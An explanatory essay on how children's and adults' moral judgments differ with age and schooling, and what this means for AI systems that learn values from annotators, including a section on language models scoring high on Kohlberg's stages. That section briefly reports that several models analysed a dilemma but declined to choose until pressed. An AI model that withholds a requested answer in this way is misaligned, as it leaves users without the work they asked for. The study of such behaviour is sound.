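Caviola and colleagues used a fairy tale to separate the effect of species from that of intelligence. In the tale, a magical snowfall long ago made some people and some monkeys much cleverer and others much less clever, and their descendants stayed that way. Only the clever ones could speak, solve hard puzzles and plan for the future, but all of them could feel emotion and pain equally and survive on their own. The participants were 64 adults and 58 children in the United States and 91 adults and 94 children in Spain. The children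 were aged six to ten. Participants were again asked whom they would save from sinking boats. In the table, a score of −1 would mean that everyone saved the person, and 1 that everyone saved the monkey.

| In the boats | US adults | US children | Spanish adults | Spanish children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clever person, less clever monkey | −0.77 | 0.12 | −0.71 | −0.27 |
| Clever person, equally clever monkey | −0.62 | −0.14 | −0.60 | −0.18 |
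| Less clever person, equally less clever monkey | −0.58 | 0.03 | −0.56 | −0.22 |
| Less clever person, clever monkey | −0.16 | 0.05 | −0.16 | 0.19 |
| Clever person, monkey cleverer than any human | −0.20 | 0.41 | −0.09 | 0.45 |

The second and third rows test speciesism most directly, because the person and the monkey differ only in species. Adults in both countries strongly favoured the person, while children did so weakly or not at all. The difference between children and adults was reliable in every comparison except that between the less clever person and the clever monkey in the United States. Caviola and colleagues conclude that children in both countries are less speciesist than adults.

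When both passengers were people or both were monkeys, adults in the two countries and Spanish children also tended to save the more intelligent one, but American children showed no reliable preference. This rules out the idea that children side with animals because they want to protect whoever is least capable. A system trained on these choices would learn to value more intelligent people's lives above other people's, a preference that most developers would reject even though adults in both countries showed it.

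Further dilemmas in Spain count against the idea that people give an animal's life a fixed value. When one boat held a less clever person and the other held five less clever monkeys, Spanish adults divided almost evenly, with an average of 0.01. If the value of lives adds up, they valued a monkey at about a fifth of a person. Most American adults in the earlier study had valued a dog at less than a hundredth of a person. Spanish and American adults gave nearly identical answers to the one-to-one dilemmas, so a difference between the countries probably doesn't explain the gap. Spanish adults may have valued the monkeys more because they were told that the monkeys could feel as much as people, or people may treat monkeys differently from dogs. The difference between Spanish children and adults was also no longer reliable in any of the dilemmas with five monkeys, which Caviola and colleagues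 say they find hard to interpret.

Another result suggests that the children weren't adding up lives. Spanish adults clearly preferred to save five less clever people over one clever person, but Spanish children had no reliable preference. If this holds more generally, children hold the two strongest preferences found in the Moral Machine less strongly than adults do. However, the single passenger was always the cleverer one, so the children may have considered the numbers but weighed them against intelligence.

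### Robots, toy bears and rocks

Children can be concerned about things that adults do not think have feelings. In *Developmental changes in the perceived moral standing of robots*, Reinecke, Wilks and Bloom told participants about a boy called Matt who pushed Drew to the ground and called him a mean name. Drew was either another boy, a humanlike robot or a toy bear. Participants rated how much this hurt Drew and whether he could feel fear, hunger, happiness and the like. In the first two experiments, 116 children aged four to 13 and 156 American adults answered on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 3 (a lot).

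| Drew was | Hurt, according to children | Hurt, according to adults | Has feelings, according to children | Has feelings, according to adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A boy | 2.78 | 2.27 | 2.50 | 2.63 |
| A robot | 2.40 | 0.76 | 1.75 | 0.34 |
| A toy bear | 2.04 | 0.86 | 1.25 | 0.29 |

Children thought Matt deserved about as much punishment for mistreating the robot as for mistreating the boy, while adults thought he deserved less for mistreating the robot. In a third experiment, with 148 children aged five to ten, the shift toward the adult view had already begun. The older the children were, the more acceptable they found it to mistreat the robot or the bear compared with mistreating the boy, though the effect was small. Reinecke and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which 15-year-olds were less likely than nine- and 12-year-olds to regard a robot as having a mind and moral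 standing.

Young children may have been pretending, as they do when they put a teddy to bed, so in a fourth experiment the researchers gave 151 children tokens that they could exchange for a prize or give away. Children gave the robot about as many tokens as the boy, though older children gave the robot fewer, relative to the boy, than younger children did. But some children also gave tokens to a rock. The experiment could not show whether they believed the rock deserved something, were pretending even though it meant giving up tokens, or wanted to look generous in front of the experimenter.

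Concern for robots seems to decline with age for a different reason than concern for animals does. As children got older, they became less likely to believe that a robot can be hungry or afraid, and the children who doubted this most also found it more acceptable to mistreat one. Children and adults may therefore share the principle that it is wrong to hurt anything that can suffer, and disagree only about whether robots can. American children and adults, by contrast, agreed about the feelings of dogs and pigs but still chose differently.

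As children grow up, they may attribute more thoughts and feelings to animals even as they value animals less relative to people. Nelder and colleagues (2026) asked 1,025 children and adolescents and 190 adults in 15 countries whether animals have thoughts or feelings. Discover Magazine's *Do Animals Think and Feel Like Us* reports that belief in animals' thoughts and feelings became more common with age, and that adults overwhelmingly held it. In the Polish experiment, adults also thought dogs and chimpanzees were more capable of feeling than children did, yet adults were more willing to sacrifice them. Better information might persuade a child that her robot is not in pain, but information about animals' feelings probably doesn't explain why adults value people so much more than animals.

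Reinecke and colleagues tested only pictures of a humanlike robot, and all their participants lived in the United States or Canada. They warn that children may think differently about AI without a body, such as a chatbot.

### Why the circle might narrow

Marshall and colleagues offer three possible explanations. Children may learn a narrower moral circle from the people around them. They may realize that time and money are limited, so that helping one person can mean not helping another. Or their concepts may mature as they learn, for instance, what special duties friends have or how hard it is to reach someone on the other side of the planet.

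Social learning best explains why older children in Germany and Uganda disagreed when younger ones had not. It could also explain why moral concern is wider in younger children, because parents and teachers tend to give small children simple messages about helping everyone. In that case, people learn both their view at six and their adult view from others. Wilks and colleagues suggest that young children in cities mostly encounter animals as friendly, talking characters in books and on screens. These children may adopt the adult view of animals in adolescence, when they learn more about meat production and animal experiments.

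Older American children may stop thinking that strangers have to help because they better understand that helping takes time or money. Younger children's generous answers would then reflect only that they don't yet understand this. But this explanation does not work well for the sinking boats, where the question itself states what would be lost and saving the dog takes no more effort than saving the person. It would also have to explain why children in India, Japan and Uganda, who must also learn about scarcity, do not narrow the duty in the same way.

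The explanation that children's concepts are maturing fits the results for robots best, since children's ideas about what a robot can feel change along with their concern for it. It may also partly explain their judgments about distance, because a five-year-old may know that an aeroplane goes far without having much idea how far. It explains less about their judgments of dogs, which many young children know very well.

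In other respects, concern widens with age. Older children are more likely than younger ones to support correcting inequalities between children of different races. They also tend to share more with strangers. This can happen even if their sense of duty narrows, since young children often keep things they think they should share, and older children may share without thinking they have to.

Wilks and colleagues describe research from 2018 in which children aged four to ten cared about a broader range of beings as they grew older. Caviola and colleagues cite the same research as evidence that five-year-olds put more animals at the centre of their moral circle than ten-year-olds do, while ten-year-olds put more people there. Both descriptions can be true if children come to care about more kinds of beings as they grow older, but people replace some of the animals at the centre.

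Apart from the five-country study of the duty to help, nearly all the evidence for narrowing comes from Western countries. The children who chose between people and animals lived in the United States, Poland and Spain, and the American and Polish children came from cities. Discover Magazine reports that urban children are more likely than rural children to believe that animals think and feel, so children who grow up herding, hunting or farming might put people first much earlier. Researchers could test this by presenting the sinking-boat dilemma to children in the kinds of societies where others have already studied sharing and punishment. If five-year-olds in herding families already chose to save the person, the late preference for humans would be a feature of modern urban childhood rather than childhood in general.

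## What schooling changes in moral judgment

Nearly all children in modern cities attend school for ten years or more, so a moral judgment that seems to come from city life may come from schooling instead. School could affect moral judgment in at least three ways. Suppose researchers ask a lawyer and an unschooled farmer whether a man may steal medicine that his dying wife needs but he can't afford.

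- School may change the verdict. The farmer says that the man may steal it, and the lawyer says that he may not.
- School may change the reasons. Both say that he may, but the farmer says that a husband looks after his wife, and the lawyer says that the right to life outweighs the right to property.
- School may change how people handle invented cases. The lawyer accepts the story as told, while the farmer asks why the man's brothers won't lend him the money and never says what he thinks about stealing.

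A reward model trained on graduates' choices would learn their verdicts, and also their reasons if the graduates prefer answers with reasoning like their own.

The best-known evidence on how people reason about invented cases comes from tests of logic rather than moral judgment. In the early 1930s, the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria told farmers in Uzbekistan that all bears in the far north are white and that Novaya Zemlya is in the far north, then asked what colour the bears there are. Many who had never attended school said they couldn't know because they had never been there. People with even a little schooling usually concluded from the two statements that the bears are white.

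But unschooled people can reason about invented moral cases if the task makes sense to them. For *Social Roles and Moral Reasoning* (1981), Harkness, Edwards and Super interviewed 12 Kipsigis men in a farming community in western Kenya, half of whom had never attended school. They introduced each story as the kind of case the men might hear at a village meeting to settle a dispute. All 12 men readily took on the task and became absorbed in it.

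Adults who never attended school tend to be older, poorer and more rural than graduates, so differences between the two groups may not be due to schooling. Random assignment would solve this problem, but researchers cannot randomly keep children out of school for ten years. They can use school-entry dates instead. If the cut-off is 1 September, a child born on 31 August may start school a year before a child born the next day, so two children of almost the same age have had different amounts of school. Laws that raise the leaving age allow a similar comparison between people born just before and just after the change. But this comparison shows the effect of an extra year only on people who would otherwise have left, and few of them go on to earn the degrees that most annotators have.

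### Heinz and the six stages

Most research on education and moral reasoning builds on Kohlberg's interviews. Crain (1985), in *Kohlberg's Stages of Moral Development*, recounts their most famous story. A woman is dying of cancer, and a druggist has discovered a drug that might save her. He paid $200 for the ingredients of a dose and charges $2,000. Her husband, Heinz, can borrow only half of the price, and the druggist refuses to sell it for less or let him pay later. Heinz breaks in and steals the drug. Kohlberg asked the interviewees whether Heinz should have done that.

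Kohlberg cared little whether people said yes or no. He classified their explanations into six stages:

| Stage | What makes an act right | A typical comment on Heinz |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Obeying authority and avoiding punishment | He was wrong, because people who steal get punished |
| 2 | Serving one's interests and making fair deals | He was right if he needs her to look after the children |
| 3 | Being a good person to those close by | He was right, because no husband should watch his wife die |
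| 4 | Keeping the law and the social order | He was wrong, because there would be chaos if everyone did this |
| 5 | Protecting basic rights and changing laws by agreement | He was right, because life matters more than property |
| 6 | Following principles that anyone could accept from any position | He was right, because even the druggist would agree if he might turn out to be the wife |

Psychologists call Stages 1 and 2 preconventional, 3 and 4 conventional, and 5 and 6 postconventional. People at most stages can reach either verdict on Heinz. A child at Stage 1 may also say that Heinz did nothing wrong, because he asked first and won't get punished.

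Kohlberg claimed that everyone moves through the stages in the same order, though not everyone reaches the last ones. His main evidence came from boys in Chicago whom he and his colleagues interviewed every three or four years for 20 years. Among the 51 boys in the main analysis, nobody skipped a stage and only about 6% showed signs of moving backwards. Four other longitudinal studies had similar results, although two found more backward movement, up to 15%. In the Chicago study, Stage 4 did not become the most common until the participants were in their twenties and thirties. Stage 5 first appeared in their mid-twenties and never became common.

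The scoring partly explains this orderly result. After earlier longitudinal studies found people who seemed to skip stages or regress, Kohlberg revised his stage definitions and scoring manual. He used seven boys from the same sample to make the revisions, then tested the new manual on the other 51. He also stopped scoring Stage 6, partly because he and other researchers could not find people who consistently reasoned that way. The boys' progress also doesn't show how much of the change came from age and how much from schooling.

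Scoring explanations also puts anyone who can't yet explain themselves at a disadvantage. Kohlberg placed the ability to justify a judgment by asking "what if everybody did that?" at Stage 6. *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment* looked at verdicts instead. Children aged four to 11 heard stories about acts that are harmless if one person does them but harmful if everyone does, and their verdicts followed a pattern comparable to that of adults. Many people may therefore use such a principle years before they can state it, if they ever can. School could be teaching them to put into words a principle they already use.

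### Villages, cities and years of school

Two large reviews examined whether the stages exist outside the United States. John Snarey's 1985 review covered 45 studies in 27 countries. *The Moral Development of the Child* reports that he concluded the stages up to 4, or up to the transition between 3 and 4, could count as universal. He found some postconventional reasoning in nearly all the urban or middle-class groups, but none in the traditional village societies. In 2007, John Gibbs and colleagues reviewed 75 studies in 23 countries and, according to *Recognizing Moral Identity as a Cultural Construct*, also concluded that the first four stages may be universal. By then, Gibbs had dropped the postconventional level from his own version of the theory. *Sociomoral Reasoning in Adults with ADHD* explains that he thought it inconsistent across cultures and treated Stages 3 and 4 as mature.

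"Universal" here means that the stage appears in many societies, not that most adults in each society reach it. Crain notes that in isolated villages and tribal communities in many countries, hardly any adults reason beyond Stage 3. Most university students do not reason beyond Stage 4 either. *Moral judgement among university students in Ica* surveyed 157 students near the end of their degrees in Peru and found only about 16% at Stages 5 and 6.

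Villagers differ from city graduates in much more than schooling. *Societal Complexity and Moral Development* (Edwards, 1975) contains some of the few figures that include adults who never went to school. Edwards's assistants interviewed 36 respected community leaders in seven places in Kenya, from rural villages to Nairobi. A mixed score means that someone used two neighbouring stages.

| Education | Stage 2 | Mixed 2 and 3 | Stage 3 | Mixed 3 and 4 |
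|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Primary | 3 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Secondary | 0 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| College | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Leaders with only primary schooling scored no higher than those who had never been to school. Three of the 12 with primary schooling reached Stage 3 or above, as did three of the 11 with no schooling, compared with ten of the 13 with secondary or college education. If schooling caused this difference, the schooling that mattered seems to have come after about age 14. But the more educated leaders also had different jobs. All four who used Stage 4 were white-collar workers, and one of them, a rural schoolteacher, had only eight years of schooling. People with some secondary education also answered in English, while those with six years of school or fewer answered in their own languages and the researchers scored a translation.

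Edwards also interviewed 25 secondary school students, with a median age just under 20. Only two reached Stage 3, a smaller share than among the unschooled leaders, who were chosen for their good judgment and were mostly much older. This suggests that schooling doesn't replace experience in settling other people's quarrels.

The Kipsigis interviews support this. The men's schooling ranged from none to eight years, and its correlation with their scores was −0.02. With only 12 men, the true correlation could be between about −0.6 and 0.6, so the result does not rule out an effect. Their reputation for honesty, measured by how often the other men named them among the most respected in the community, correlated with their scores at 0.72. The six men whom neighbours often asked to settle disputes scored higher than the other six, who had similar schooling and wealth.

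The moral leaders and the other men reached the same verdicts by different reasoning. In each group, four men said it was right to steal the drug and two said it was wrong. All 12 thought that stealing money from a shop was worse than tricking an old man out of the same amount, because in a village everyone knows who the trickster is and can make him repay it. Eleven of the 12 said that a son should give his father money that the father had promised to let him keep. A system that learned only from these men's verdicts could not have distinguished the moral leaders from the rest.

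Edwards thinks that Stage 3 suits a community where everybody knows everybody, and Stage 4 suits a state with courts, police and strangers. Kipsigis elders settle a dispute by restoring good relations between the people involved, so they seldom need the Stage 4 argument that society would collapse if everyone broke the law. City life could teach people to argue this way even if they never went to school. But hardly any of these studies include unschooled people in cities, or graduates who have spent their lives in villages.

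Some of the gap may also be a measurement artefact. *The History and the Future of the Psychology of Filial Piety* reports that researchers in Chinese societies could not fit many people's answers into Kohlberg's scheme, which took Western individualism and liberalism as the mark of maturity. In 1985, Anne Tietjen and Lawrence Walker described a village leader in Papua New Guinea who told them that if a man had to steal to save his wife because nobody would help him, the community had caused the problem. His answer expresses a principle of collective responsibility, which a scorer who expects to hear about individual rights might easily miss.

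### A multiple-choice test of moral reasoning

Interviews take hours to score, so in the 1970s James Rest developed the Defining Issues Test, a multiple-choice alternative. People read six dilemmas, including Heinz's. For each one, they read 12 statements of what might matter, such as whether the community should uphold its laws, and rank the four most important. The first choice earns four points, the second three, the third two and the fourth one, for a total of 60 across the six dilemmas. The main score is the percentage of these points that go to postconventional statements. Someone who ranks a postconventional statement first in every dilemma, and includes no others in the top four, scores 24 out of 60, or 40%.

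Scores rise steeply with education. Rest and his colleagues reported averages in the 20s for junior high school students, the 30s for senior high school students, the 40s for college students and the 60s for doctoral students in moral philosophy and political science. In large mixed samples, education accounted for 30% to 50% of the variation in scores. These figures compare different people, and those who stay in education may have reasoned differently all along. Rest and Stephen Thoma therefore followed a small group for several years after high school. They found that further education predicted later scores even after controlling for earlier ones. This doesn't establish whether college changed people or attracted those who were about to change anyway.

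Critics suspect that the Defining Issues Test (DIT) measures how familiar people are with academic language. The philosophers and political scientists did so well that Rest used them to define the top of the scale, according to the University of Alabama's *About the DIT*. A high score therefore means picking the considerations that these academics pick. In 1983, Nicholas Emler and colleagues showed that conservative and moderate students raised their scores when asked to answer as a left-wing radical would, so the students had recognised the postconventional statements but preferred others when answering for themselves. In 1995, Cheryl Sanders, David Lubinski and Camilla Benbow argued that verbal ability explained why intellectually gifted adolescents scored so far above others of their age.

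Rest had anticipated part of this problem. He included statements that sound lofty but mean nothing, and discarded the answers of people who ranked too many of them highly. This screens out people who are impressed by any grand phrase, but not those who have learned at university which grand phrases are respectable.

The test also doesn't require anyone to produce an argument. Crain describes experiments in which adolescents preferred the highest-stage argument they heard, whether or not they fully understood it. An annotator who compares two chatbot answers also chooses an argument without having to produce one, and she may not fully understand the one she chooses. If she prefers the answer that mentions dignity and rights, the reward model will learn to score those words highly, even if she would have made the same decision for a plainer reason.

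### Experiments with schooling

Classroom experiments show that teaching can change the reasons people give for their moral judgments. Kohlberg's student Moshe Blatt led 12 weekly discussions in which sixth-graders argued about dilemmas and heard arguments one stage above their own. Over half of them moved up a full stage. According to Crain, later attempts produced smaller gains, usually a third of a stage or less, but these were still larger than those in classes without the discussions. The scores don't measure whether the pupils also changed their minds about what people should do.

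A 2020 study by Alexander Cappelen, John List, Anya Samek and Bertil Tungodden provides better evidence about verdicts. The researchers randomly assigned American children aged three and four to a full-time preschool, to a programme that trained and paid their parents to teach them at home, or to a control group. When the children were seven or eight, they decided how to divide real rewards. Children who had attended preschool were more egalitarian than the control group. Those whose parents had been in the programme gave more weight to efficiency, which means making the total as large as possible even if the shares are unequal.

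Because chance decided who went to preschool, wealth and family background cannot explain these results. *Social Influences on Early Fairness Expectations in Toddlers* points out that preschool children watch adults divide snacks and toys many times a day, and that teachers actively encourage them to share. These experiences likely explain the effect. Children in the control group also started ordinary school by age five or six, so the experiment measured the effect of starting early, not the difference between schooled and unschooled people.

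An older experiment suggests that such effects can last. In the 1970s, the Abecedarian Project in North Carolina randomly assigned infants from poor families to high-quality childcare and education or to a control group. *Early childhood investment impacts social decision-making four decades later* reports how participants played an ultimatum game, in which rejecting a proposed division of money leaves both players with nothing. Those who had received the early education strongly rejected unequal divisions, including ones in their own favour, even at significant cost to themselves. *Mental Health and Social Development Effects of the Abecedarian Approach* found that they also chose more equal divisions than both the control group and a sample of young adults from the general population. The programme also improved participants' later education, so the effect at 40 may reflect their experiences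 in their twenties as much as those in infancy.

Both experiments moved people towards equality, but among the Norwegian pupils, the oldest accepted unequal rewards. If schooling contributed to both results, it does not always change people's views of fairness in the same way. A preschool where everyone gets the same snack and a secondary school that awards grades could teach opposite lessons, and a measure of "years of education" would not distinguish between them.

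The best experiment on older students concerns a judgment about harm. Willa Friedman, Michael Kremer, Edward Miguel and Rebecca Thornton followed up a scholarship programme for girls in randomly chosen Kenyan primary schools. The programme had raised test scores and secondary schooling. Several years later, young women from those schools were less likely to accept domestic violence. They were also less willing to accept political authority and more likely to regard political violence as legitimate. Schooling changed these judgments, although the money and competition that came with the scholarships could also have affected them.

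Reforms of compulsory schooling give wider but less direct evidence. Charlotte Cavaillé and John Marshall studied six reforms in five Western European countries and found in 2019 that people who had to stay at secondary school for at least an extra year were less hostile to immigration later in life. But when Bram Lancee and Oriane Sarrasin followed young people in Switzerland through their education, their attitudes to immigrants barely changed. This suggests that it was mostly people who were already more tolerant who chose to study longer. Both findings could be right, because the reforms affected teenagers who would otherwise have left school early, while the Swiss students mostly continued by choice. If so, an extra year of school at 15 may change attitudes even though a degree does not, and the large gap in attitudes between graduates and everyone else would partly reflect who goes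 to university.

### Language models at the top of the scale

Language models learn from a great deal of text by educated writers, including textbooks that explain Kohlberg's stages and what a good answer about Heinz looks like, so it is not surprising that they score well. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave Heinz's story and five other dilemmas to 13 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1. Language models then sorted more than 600 answers into stages. They put 10% at Stage 4, 55% at Stage 5 and 31% at Stage 6, compared with rough estimates of about half, 15% and 5% for human adults. Kohlberg had stopped scoring Stage 6 because he could find hardly anyone who reached it.

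The smallest model, with eight billion parameters, averaged 5.17. Models averaged 5.61 when asked to answer as a moral philosopher and 5.20 when asked the plain question, but the difference was not reliable. Kasat and colleagues suggest that models have acquired the language of mature moral reasoning from alignment training, such as reinforcement learning from human preferences, without the development that normally precedes it in people. They call this moral ventriloquism and acknowledge that behaviour alone can't prove it.

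Kasat and colleagues treat a model's similar scores on all six dilemmas as a sign that it isn't responding to the problem, but this evidence is weaker than it looks. Two answers at the same stage can differ entirely in content, and Kohlberg expected people to reason at a similar stage across dilemmas. His participants did so about two thirds of the time. Kasat and colleagues also report that some models gave high-stage reasons for choices that fit a lower stage. But it is hard to see how a choice alone could have a stage. In Kohlberg's theory, stages describe reasons, and the Kipsigis men show how people can make the same choice for reasons at different stages.

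As a partial check on the claim about alignment training, Kasat and colleagues point to Qwen3-30B Coder, a model tuned for coding. It used a sparser moral vocabulary and, they say, had lower stage scores than comparable general models. But its average of 5.33 was higher than those of six of the other 12 models, including Qwen3-32B, a general model of about the same size from the same developer, which averaged 5.00. High scores may come just as much from the text that all these models were trained on before alignment training. The models that did the scoring were trained on similar text and may have given higher scores to answers that used the same phrases.

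Other tests make it even easier for models to repeat what they have read. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) asked models to estimate what percentage of their own difficult moral decisions fall at each of Kohlberg's stages. A model can answer from knowledge of the theory, regardless of how it makes decisions. In the same study, several models analysed a dilemma but declined to choose until pressed. *EMNLP* (2025) used dilemmas written for teachers, which models are less likely to have seen in textbooks. Models playing teachers did well at abstract moral reasoning but struggled with emotionally complex situations.

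High scores on these tests cannot establish that a model's judgments are stable, because the verdict doesn't affect the score. A model could say one day that Heinz should steal the drug because life outweighs property, say the next that he shouldn't because laws rest on mutual agreement, and score 5 both times. To test stability, researchers would have to repeat the question, change details that shouldn't matter, such as the names or the currency, and change some that should, such as whether the drug works. If the model still said Heinz should steal a drug that doesn't work, and still cited the value of life, learned phrasing would be the better explanation for its answer. Kasat and colleagues propose something similar, with pairs of dilemmas in which the most high-minded reason supports the wrong act.

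### Which schooling artefacts the evidence supports

The evidence that schooling changes moral judgment is strongest for the reasons people give for their judgments. Classroom discussion raises stage scores, scores rise with education, and the top of the Defining Issues Test scale was fitted to academics. Postconventional explanations, at least in the form the tests recognise, are therefore probably a product of schooling. Nobody has shown that school is their only source, because courts, cities and office work usually come with schooling and their effects are hard to separate. The habit of accepting an invented premise also seems to depend partly on schooling, although the Kipsigis interviews suggest that a familiar setting can make up for a lack of schooling.

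Education can change verdicts too, as the preschool experiments show for equal shares and the Kenyan scholarships show for domestic violence. But these experiments changed how many people reach a given verdict, and none of them shows that a verdict exists only because of formal education. Children in many countries favour equal shares, and many people who never finished school condemn wife-beating.

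The broader claims about schooling are still only possibilities. Schooling might explain why the university students in the Brazilian and American study that Haidt led saw harmless offences as a private matter, but those students were also richer. It might also explain why city children come to rank people so far above animals, but nobody has tested this by comparing children of the same age with different amounts of schooling. School-entry dates would make such a comparison fairly easy. Until someone does it, a developer who finds that graduates agree on a moral verdict has reason to check it with people who left school early. The developer has much stronger reason to doubt that the way graduates explain the verdict reflects what everyone values.

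## Does a judgment's developmental origin count for or against it?

Finding out that school shaped a judgment does not settle whether to trust it. School may have taught a graduate to notice something that matters, or only to repeat what her teachers thought. The same goes for family, religion and the other influences of childhood. Sher (2001), in *But I Could Be Wrong*, observes that almost anyone with a sufficiently different upbringing would now hold very different moral beliefs. He argues that this fact, together with persistent moral disagreement, seriously challenges the authority of our judgments. For value learning, the challenge looks like this:

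1. Adults' moral judgments depend on their upbringing, including their schooling.
2. With a different upbringing, the same adults would have made different judgments.
3. A judgment that depends on such accidents is not reliable.
4. So the values that an AI system learns from adults' judgments are not reliable.

### Testing the premises

The first premise is true of many judgments, but to very different degrees. Preschool made American children more egalitarian, and scholarships made young Kenyan women less accepting of domestic violence. But people in Bhubaneswar and Chicago, who grew up very differently, agreed that it is wrong to kick a sleeping dog. They must have learned how a dog shows pain, but their judgment does not seem to depend on where they learned it.

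The second premise is therefore doubtful for the most widely shared judgments. But a judgment can survive any change of upbringing and still be untrustworthy. Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, imagines discovering that a dictator has brainwashed us. If he had brainwashed everyone, nobody would disagree, but we would still have reason to doubt our beliefs. Conversely, Kahane (2011) points out in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* that Einstein might never have come to believe in relativity if he had been a better musician, and this is no reason to doubt relativity. We therefore cannot tell whether people are right by asking what they would have believed in other circumstances.

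The third premise is the weakest. Someone who rejects a belief merely because of what caused it commits the genetic fallacy. Kahane's example is a speculation that Karl Marx's ideas about alienation came from a painful skin disease. Even if that were true, a critic would have to find something wrong with Marx's reasons.

This objection has a limit, because people eventually run out of reasons. A woman may explain that lying is wrong because it destroys trust, and that losing trust is bad because people get hurt. If someone asks why it is bad for people to get hurt, she may only be able to say that it obviously is. When a judgment rests on an intuition, there are no further reasons to examine, so how the intuition arose matters more.

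Mathematics provides another objection to the third premise. Many people know that 7 × 8 = 56 only because they went to school. Sher notes that children who learn arithmetic by rote would believe different sums if their teachers had set different ones, but teachers set these sums because there are good reasons to accept them. *Human altruism, evolution and moral philosophy* (2017) argues that if people sometimes form moral beliefs because they recognise good reasons, an explanation of those beliefs that mentions only scientific causes will be as incomplete as the same kind of explanation of competent mathematical beliefs.

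Mathematics shows that the third premise is false as a general rule, but it does not show that moral judgments are reliable. Anyone who doubts that 7 × 8 = 56 can lay out seven rows of eight eggs and count them. People who never learned the multiplication table also tend to have no answer rather than a different one. Sher makes a similar point about factual beliefs. If members of another society blame spirits for a disease that microbes cause, he can see why his own background put him in a better position to know. It is much harder to find a comparable way to check whether a family may eat its dead dog.

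The step to the conclusion also has problems. Even if individual annotators were unreliable, their errors would largely cancel out if their upbringings biased them in different directions. But shared influences, such as 16 years of school, would still affect the combined judgments however many people the developers hired.

The conclusion also depends on what the system is supposed to learn. Kahane argues that a moral belief can miss the truth in this way only if objectivism is correct, meaning that moral truths do not depend on anyone's attitudes. On the opposite view, people's deepest concerns make things valuable, so there is no separate truth for those concerns to miss. Developers who only want a chatbot to serve what its users value could accept the users' upbringing as part of how they came to value it. They would still need to watch for judgments that rest on factual mistakes or conflict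 with a user's own standards. Developers who want the chatbot to be right, whatever its users think, would also need to consider whether upbringing led the people it learns from to false moral judgments.

### Which origins are a reason for doubt

Suppose two people stop blaming a driver who hit a cyclist. The first has learned that the driver could not have seen the cyclist, and the second has learned that the driver is rich and might offer her a job. Both changed their minds because of something they learned, but only the first responded to a fact that bears on blame.

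Philosophers call an argument that uses a belief's origin to undermine it a debunking argument. Kahane gives the general form:

- Causal premise: a certain process explains why a person holds a belief.
- Epistemic premise: that process is off track, meaning that it does not tend to lead people to the truth.
- Conclusion: the person is not justified in holding the belief.

Forming a belief by flipping a coin is off track, and so is a mother's admiration for her son if she would have admired him just as much for doing the opposite. The causal premise is demanding because it requires that no better process also led to the belief. If Marx's illness had only drawn his attention to a problem for which he then found good evidence, the argument would fail. Even a successful debunking argument does not show that the belief is false, and people on both sides of a dispute may hold their beliefs for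 bad reasons.

Vavova offers a way to decide when a judgment's origin should worry us. In her main example, participants in an experiment watch a video, read data on whether pets help chronically ill elderly patients, and become convinced that they do. The experimenters then reveal that half the videos contained hidden cues that led people to misread the data. Suppose people judge such data correctly 90% of the time without the cues and 50% of the time with them. A participant who doesn't know which video she watched should expect to be right about 70% of the time, halfway between the two. She can't use her belief that pets help as evidence that she saw a harmless video, because that belief is in doubt.

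Vavova's principle is that people should lose confidence in a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken. An independent reason cannot rely on the belief itself or the arguments for it. The mere possibility of error is not enough. If it were, we would have to give up nearly everything we believe.

Vavova applies this principle to the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who chose to study at Oxford instead of Harvard in 1961. He later noticed that Oxford graduates of his generation tended to accept a certain distinction between kinds of truth, while Harvard graduates tended to reject it, although both knew the same arguments. Cohen had no reason to think that Oxford trained philosophers better. Since one group had to be wrong, she concludes that he should have become less confident.

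Developers may be in Cohen's position when they consider harmless offences, which students in Philadelphia mostly tolerated and less privileged adults nearby mostly condemned. If developers have no independent reason to think that either group judges such questions better, they should be less sure of both answers. They cannot assume that the students' answer is right and use that as a reason to favour the students' judgment.

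In *Contingency Anxiety and the Epistemology of Disagreement*, Mogensen (2016) defends the view that if the accidents of our background undermine a belief, they do so because disagreement gives us reason to doubt it. Vavova replies that disagreement is only one kind of evidence of error. The case of the dictator who brainwashes everyone supports her, because the resulting beliefs are suspect even though nobody disagrees. On her view, even when all annotators share a judgment, we still need to ask how they came to agree.

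Often nobody knows enough about how a judgment arose to say whether the process was reliable. Yarandi (2023), in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, argues that in such grey cases a person who learns of an irrelevant influence on her belief has reason to investigate the question further, even if she need not give up the belief. Most age differences in moral judgment are currently grey cases, because researchers have measured the changes more thoroughly than their causes.

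### Trusting maturity

We could avoid investigating each judgment separately by trusting the more mature ones. Kohlberg defended a version of this rule in a 1971 talk, *Indoctrination Versus Relativity in Value Education*. He claimed that each of his stages organises moral thought better than the one before, because it keeps the earlier considerations, draws new distinctions among them and applies to more people. He compared this to progress in science.

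Kohlberg's best evidence that higher stages are better is that people seem to move only upward through them. Children understand the stages below their own and often the next one up, which they tend to prefer. If a child at Stage 3 argues with one at Stage 4, the Stage 3 child tends to move up, while the Stage 4 child understands the Stage 3 argument and rejects it. Someone who has understood both views is in a better position to choose between them than someone who has understood only one. Kohlberg denied that children were merely impressed by sophisticated language, because then they would prefer the highest stage to the one just above their own. But they may simply prefer the most sophisticated language they can understand.

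Kohlberg also reported that people at higher stages behaved better. In Stanley Milgram's experiment, an experimenter ordered participants to give another person what seemed to be electric shocks. Three quarters of those at Stage 6 refused or stopped, compared with 13% of those at lower stages. Among 100 sixth-graders, 20% of those at Stages 5 and 6 cheated on a test, compared with 75% of the rest. However, the sixth-graders placed at Stages 5 and 6 probably would not have reached Stage 5 under Kohlberg's revised scoring.

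One of Kohlberg's examples shows why a later verdict is not always better. He asked a boy called Richard whether a doctor should end the life of a dying woman who requests it because of her pain.

| Age | Stage | Richard's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | Mixed 2 and 3 | It is up to her, since she is in terrible pain |
| 16 | 4 | He isn't sure, but in one way it is murder, because life comes from God |
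| 20 | 5 | Her own choice matters, because human beings have rights |

Richard's reasons may have improved each time, but his verdict changed between 13 and 16 and had mostly changed back by 20. Anyone who always trusted the later stage would have rejected his early respect for the woman's choice when he was 16 and accepted it again when he was 20. People also don't always move up the stages as they get older. Kohlberg described college students who dropped from conventional reasoning to Stage 2 and later grew out of it.

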